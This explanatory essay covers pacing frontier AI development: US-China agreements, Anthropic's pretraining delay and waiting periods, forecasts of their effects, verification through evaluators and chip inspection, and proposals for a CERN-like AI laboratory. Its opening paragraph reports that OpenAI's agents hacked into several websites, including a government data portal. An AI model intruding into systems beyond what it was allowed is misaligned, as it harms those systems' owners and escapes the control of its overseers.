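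The channel addresses the risk that one government will mistake an AI agent's hacking for an attack ordered by the other. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents hacked into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick and credible way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the intrusion. How well the channel works will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. It is unclear whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

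The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable AI may become. Its scope also depends on which operations count as major.

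Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

By the end of November, "joint guardrails" were also coming, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*, but neither government had defined what they would limit. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had said that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve such talks. Chan still thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

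| Step | Who is covered | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, from September | Anthropic and OpenAI | What a company can hide from the evaluators it admits |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September | United States and China | Nothing, since they only exchange information |
| White House Accord, September | Six American companies | Only what each company chooses to limit |
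| Military agreement, November | United States and China | Launching major operations with no person involved |
| Training delay, November | Anthropic | The start of one training run |
| 14-day wait, November | Anthropic | Early use of new frontier models to develop better ones |

Only the last two affect the speed of development, and both apply to a single company.

### Why six weeks may amount to three days

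Anthropic announced both measures on 30 November in Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data.

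Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

The essay calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says it is probably slightly too low.

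The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters are unsure about many of the inputs, so the model gives a wide range of possible delays, and the estimate is the median. The estimated delay is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with their existing AI models. During the six weeks, they lose only the extra speed that a newer model would have given them.

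If, for example, research went 6% faster with the next model than with the current one, getting that model 42 days late would set research back by about 2.5 days (0.06 × 42). The loss could be even smaller, because a training run that starts in January can use what researchers have learned since November.

The AI Futures Project expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop better ones. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait while AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model,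 so the delays add up.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their estimates don't independently confirm the first set of figures, since any error in the shared model affects both sets. But both delays are far shorter than the one or two years that Amodei hoped to gain.

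The AI Futures Project has campaigned for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so it has a motive to find modest measures inadequate. But it welcomed the waiting periods, and others can run its model. Even if the estimate for the training delay were ten times too low, the delay would be only about a month.

The company and its critics are also measuring different effects of a delay. A six-week delay could end Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still barely change when the first dangerous system arrives, because OpenAI would be free to build it. Investors do not seem to have expected a heavy cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though part of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock that day.

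### Checking what companies do

As the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin. There is some evidence that the delay is real, because the company had already mentioned a postponement of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic is still the only source for the delay's exact length.

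Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. Anthropic has said it is giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, "employee-like" access to its premises and staff, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Four METR researchers had already spent 11 weeks at the company in an earlier project, which shows what such access can achieve. On 5 November, two months after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, they reported that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping.

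Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is reasonable, but it means the information people need to trust a slowdown could also help competitors speed up.

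According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI are both giving evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent, but they have legal powers to enter a bank and see its records, while AI evaluators depend on the company's permission. In his second essay, Amodei therefore asks for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods, and let the government block dangerous models.

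OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of limit, in which developers would agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure usually means a more capable model. This would cap development directly, but no company has yet agreed to such a limit.

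Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could cheat. For example, a company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would do badly at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

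### Checking chips and data centres

An agreement with China would need checks that work between governments that do not trust each other. Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty because either side could secretly break it. People who think an agreement is possible usually reply that the chips and electricity needed to train a leading model are hard to hide.

Satellites can find large data centres, such as Huawei's at Horinger. But an image cannot show what the chips inside are calculating, and computing power spread over many small or underground sites is much harder to see.

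Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less from a computer in Singapore means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. This is useful against smuggling, but it works only for chips that have the feature, and it does not show what they are doing.

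In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are used for. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training, developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would compare the two on a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips in a data centre took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

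That calculation assumes that inspectors know about every data centre, including any that use smuggled chips, and that nobody has tampered with the chips. Both governments would also have to let foreigners examine equipment that holds commercial and military secrets. And a forbidden project will become easier to hide as better methods reduce the number of chips it needs.

Rules on large pretraining runs would be much easier to verify than a waiting period, though the AI Futures Project estimates that a waiting period would slow AI more. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so inspectors have a fair chance of noticing it. A waiting period would be harder to enforce because the same model on the same chips can be serving customers, doing safety research or designing its successor. Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts safety work, and the company decides what qualifies.

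The military agreement is harder still to check. Nothing visible from outside shows whether an officer approved an attack or a computer did.

### The Chinese charge that pacing protects an American lead

Chinese state media treated the September essay as a move against China. Qi, writing in the Global Times, quoted several experts who saw the call for a slowdown and Washington's refusal as two versions of the same policy. Ma Jihua, who studies the telecom industry, said that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". Ma predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

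China's government was milder. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development of AI. Guo did not rule out limits, and China agreed to the incident channel 12 days later. Zhou Mi, another of the newspaper's experts, said the major economies should coordinate more because no country could deal with AI's challenges alone.

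The charge is partly right. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's plan combines pacing with tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against distillation, and he says a slowdown must not let China overtake. Ma's prediction also looked right in early November, when METR found Anthropic speeding up. The later training delay counts against it a little, since Anthropic slowed slightly without waiting for any competitor to do the same.

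Amodei's plan needs either China's cooperation or controls strong enough to hold China back. He estimates that American companies are at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, but he would like to slow development by a year or two. If the United States did this alone, it could lose its whole lead, though it might lose less because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

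Lifland's approach would require the United States to take the first risk. Amodei's avoids that risk but gives China less reason to cooperate. On 16 November, two days before the leaders gathered in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to cut off more of China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to slow China's AI development whether or not it slowed its own.

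## CERN and the proposals for a shared AI laboratory

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that about two dozen countries fund together. In 2012, physicists there used its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), to find the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades. The United States had started to build a much more powerful collider, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. Politicians and researchers now often call for a "CERN for AI", although they disagree about what such a laboratory would do.

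### Two colliders

A collider smashes two beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Higher-energy collisions can produce heavier particles. In 1983 CERN discovered two important ones, the W and Z bosons, and many American physicists feared that their country was losing its lead. President Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in 1987, and its supporters presented it to Congress as a way to restore American leadership. The table gives collision energies in teraelectronvolts (TeV).

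| | SSC | LHC |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 87 km, all new | 27 km, left over from an earlier collider |
| Planned collision energy | 40 TeV | 14 TeV |
| Approval | 1987 | 1994 |
| Result | Cancelled in 1993 | First beam in 2008, Higgs boson in 2012 |

The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $10 billion in 1993. The Department of Energy hoped to get about $1.7 billion from abroad but received firm offers for only a small fraction of that, and Japan, the most likely large donor, never committed. The United States had chosen the design and a site in Texas before it asked for money, and it was in effect asking other governments to help pay for a machine meant to put America ahead of them.

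In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 280 to 150 to stop the collider, one day after it had voted to keep the space station by a margin of one. The Senate wanted to continue the project, but the House prevailed in October. By then the collider had cost about $2 billion, and contractors had dug roughly a quarter of the tunnel.

CERN's members approved the LHC the following year. Non-members Japan, India, Russia, Canada and the United States contributed money or parts. The United States agreed in 1997 to contribute $531 million. The LHC started three years late. Nine days after the first beam, an electrical fault wrecked some of its magnets and delayed the first collisions until late 2009.

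### Why CERN's members kept paying

Twelve European countries founded CERN by a treaty that took effect in 1954. Each member pays a share of the budget based on its national income, and Germany pays the most, about a fifth. The members' council plans spending several years ahead. Most contributions are in cash, unlike ITER's, which are in kind, so CERN can choose its own suppliers and pay for repairs itself. Each member has one vote on the council, and a simple majority settles most questions, according to the British think tank Chatham House.

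CERN paid for most of the LHC out of this ordinary budget. The SSC needed a new and larger sum from Congress every year, which gave its opponents repeated chances to cancel it.

A government also saves little by leaving CERN. A member that pays 5% of the budget saves only that 5%, and its physicists lose their part in the whole laboratory. Congress was paying for most of the SSC, so it could save most of the remaining cost by cancelling the project.

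The treaty did not stop members from cutting back. In 1996 Germany, which was still paying for reunification, pressured the other members into lowering contributions. In 2001 managers found that the LHC would cost nearly a fifth more than planned, so CERN borrowed money and cut other research. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Austria announced in May 2009 that it would leave but reversed the decision that month. These governments could slow the LHC or stop paying for it, but none could cancel it alone.

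The SSC had other problems that no treaty would have solved. Physicists quarrelled with managers from the defence industry over how to run it. It also needed a new laboratory on a rural site, while the LHC had an existing tunnel, staff and smaller accelerators to feed it. The end of the Cold War had weakened the prestige argument for building it, and the new Congress wanted to reduce the deficit. An LHC that belonged to one country might have survived too, because it was much cheaper to finish. But the treaty probably best explains how the LHC got through the cuts of 1996 and the overspending of 2001.

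If Congress had not cancelled its funding, the SSC would have started around 2003 and would very likely have found the Higgs boson several years before the LHC did. It could also have looked for much heavier particles.

CERN now also appeals to rivalry. It wants to build a 91-kilometre collider for around 15 billion Swiss francs, and its council will consider the plan around 2028. In a brochure, CERN quotes a warning from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, that Europe could lose its leadership in particle physics if a Chinese collider started first.

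### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The scientist Gary Marcus was an early advocate of a large international AI laboratory that would share its results with the world, as *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) recounts. Many others have since used CERN's name for their proposals, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five different concepts behind it and no consistent view of the laboratory's form or purpose. Most proposals aim to catch up with the leading developers, to do safety research, or to bring all frontier AI work into one project.

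**Catching up** is the most popular aim in Europe. In *CERN for AI*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues proposed a European laboratory with a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. At the time, the EU's public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them older models, while Microsoft reportedly wanted 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

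*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes also including countries outside Europe. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is one of its 29 authors. The paper argues that medium-sized countries must otherwise choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries can share that cost and then each pay for their own use.

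The cost of leading projects is rising fast. Abecassis and colleagues project future costs by extending past trends, but they warn that this method is unreliable.

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

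A leading developer also pays for many experiments and failed attempts. The three-year budget that Juijn and colleagues proposed would last about a year at the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that a joint laboratory would not have to match that spending, since DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have long worked for American companies, so it counts researchers a laboratory could try to recruit rather than those who would join.

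In October 2025, the known AI computing clusters in the other G7 countries had about a fourteenth of the computing power of those in the United States. If each halving of computing power sets a project back about three months, a rate inferred from the Institute for Progress's figures for China, a project using all those non-American clusters would be about a year behind the United States. This estimate is optimistic because no government would hand over every chip and a new laboratory would lack experienced teams. The project would hardly change the pace of frontier AI development, but it could speed up the use of AI in its member countries and would protect them if an American or Chinese supplier cut them off.

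*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER, which would do safety research with its own computing power and access to companies' models. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* also concludes that research on AI risk suits an international body better than a national one. A safety laboratory is the proposal most like CERN, because it could publish most of its results and every country would benefit from them. It could also make pacing easier to sustain, as faster safety research does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

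The main weakness of a shared laboratory is its access to companies' models. Chatham House notes that the laboratory would depend on companies to show it their best models, and that safety researchers may learn more by working inside those companies. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have already had problems with access.

**One project for all frontier AI.** Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, favours merging the work of many companies and countries. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes that they first build secure chips and data centres, then agree on how to make very capable systems safe, and only then pool their knowledge of how to make them more capable. Like Aschenbrenner, Brundage thinks a large lead would leave time to deal with safety problems. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further and proposes that only a single international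 body be allowed to develop advanced AI.

A merged project would have more control over the pace than any company has now, but it would not necessarily be slow. It would have everyone's chips and methods, and would not repeat experiments that a competitor had already done. Whether it went faster or slower would depend on its managers and on whether its members could detect secret work elsewhere.

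### What Europe has started

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she wanted to repeat in AI the success of CERN. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that a Commission spokeswoman later called the reference to CERN symbolic. The largest part of the plan is a set of computing centres called gigafactories, and the Commission opened bidding for them on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

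Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* reports that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. But the Commission can commit only about €1 billion now, and the rest of its share depends on an EU budget that is still being negotiated. Construction should begin in early 2027, and the first centres should open in mid-2028. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five to be ready by 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will be American.

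These centres will rent out computing power rather than serve as a laboratory. The EU's AI research institute, RAISE, is a network without a central site and has €107 million in funding, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*.

A smaller group of countries may create a real laboratory. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the first phase should bring together more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and help from engineers. The governments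 will form a consortium to own the non-profit laboratory. It has no director yet, and the organisers plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

The seven governments are also considering giving EFAI 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each were as fast as an H100, they would have about 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre. Even if it were all cash, €1 billion would pay for less than half of the leading training run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2027.

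EFAI's founders want to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science. EFAI is therefore not a serious attempt to catch up with the American companies by building the same models. This focus is reasonable for a small laboratory, because a new method could matter a great deal and companies under commercial pressure may neglect it.

EFAI also seems to be late. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes a very similar plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a "European Frontier AI Initiative", due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project, as its initials and research plans suggest, it is most of a year behind schedule.

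Hoos and Irgens, two leaders of a European association of AI laboratories, had already complained in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's plans were nothing like CERN. They attribute CERN's success to its treaty, stable public funding, independence from industry and concentration in one place, among other things. EFAI is closer to this model than the gigafactories are, since several governments will jointly own it. But it has no treaty of its own, and companies have promised most of its resources, and for only five years. If a few partners changed their minds, they could harm EFAI far more than Austria could have harmed CERN.

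Rivalry has helped bring these governments together. At the Paris summit where they launched EFAI, President Emmanuel Macron said of AI that "we want to win this race", and von der Leyen mentioned American and Chinese limits on access to technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

### The Baruch Plan

A technology with military value is much harder to share than particle physics. In 1946 American advisers proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. It would also do its own research, so that no country understood the technology better. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added that countries that broke the rules should face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

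Under Baruch's plan, the United States offered to give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards, which meant the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

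A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Better terms might not have prevented that test, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, before the talks began.

British scientists had helped to build the first American bombs, but in August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with allies such as Britain. Britain then developed a bomb on its own and tested it in 1952.

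CERN's founders avoided this problem by leaving out the dangerous part of nuclear science. The treaty requires the laboratory to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to make its results public. In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert argues that the United States supported CERN partly because a laboratory without reactors would advance science without spreading weapons, although he calls his account a patchwork of inferences.

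Nobody can divide frontier AI so neatly, because a model that is good at writing software is usually also good at breaking into computers. If the United States and China merged their work, the United States would have to give up its lead before it knew whether China was hiding another project, and China would have to open its laboratories while American companies were still ahead. A model is also easier to take than a uranium plant, since a member could copy its weights and leave. These objections are strongest against a single world project, weaker against a European laboratory, whose members are mostly allies, and weakest against a laboratory that studies safety.

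### Secrecy, hosting, speed and power

Secrecy causes trouble even among allies. AI companies protect their methods mostly as trade secrets, while CERN publishes its results. Brundage suggests dividing a merged project so that no single person knows all its methods, but admits that this could make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. Juijn and colleagues propose publishing the results that are safe and protecting the rest. Someone would still have to decide which results are safe, and members with military interests would often disagree.

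The choice of host is also more sensitive than it was for CERN, because a government that seized an AI laboratory would gain its models and chips, whereas the LHC has no military use. Juijn and colleagues propose one site for researchers and up to five for computing, which would prevent any host from taking everything. Splitting the computing would sacrifice some performance and might lead to a long argument over sites, as happened with ITER. Europe has already raised its planned number of gigafactories from four or five to as many as seven, partly to spread them among regions. The chip supplier would also keep some power wherever the chips were located, because it could refuse to sell replacements.

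Critics also expect a joint laboratory to be too slow. According to Seifert, CERN's founders took about four and a half years to go from the first public proposal to a ratified treaty. If the cost of a leading training run kept growing 2.4-fold a year, as Abecassis and colleagues assume, it would rise about 50-fold in that time. Chatham House replies that an AI laboratory could grow in stages, because adding chips to a data centre is much easier than adding magnets to half a collider. Abecassis and colleagues would also let appointed managers act without constantly seeking governments' consent. A small group like EFAI can start without a treaty and negotiate one later, but until then it would be easy to cancel.

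*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues more broadly that a new laboratory able to catch up with the leading companies would do little for safety, while merging those companies would help but is unrealistic. It recommends instead a treaty limiting dangerous AI, followed by an agency to check compliance. This is persuasive if the main obstacle is a lack of rules. If researchers do not yet know how to control very capable systems, rules can allow more time for the research, but someone still has to do it.

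A single world project would also give its leaders enormous power. Brundage proposes protecting whistleblowers, publishing who can change a model's behaviour, and making it impossible to remove a model without many people noticing. These safeguards would help against a few dishonest managers, but less if the most powerful member governments agreed to misuse the system.

Merging all research could also mean that everyone makes the same mistake. CERN dealt with this by putting two large, separately designed detectors on the LHC, each with its own team. Both teams found the Higgs boson, which made the discovery much more convincing than a single result. A joint AI laboratory could likewise pay competing teams to test each other's safety methods, though they would duplicate some work.
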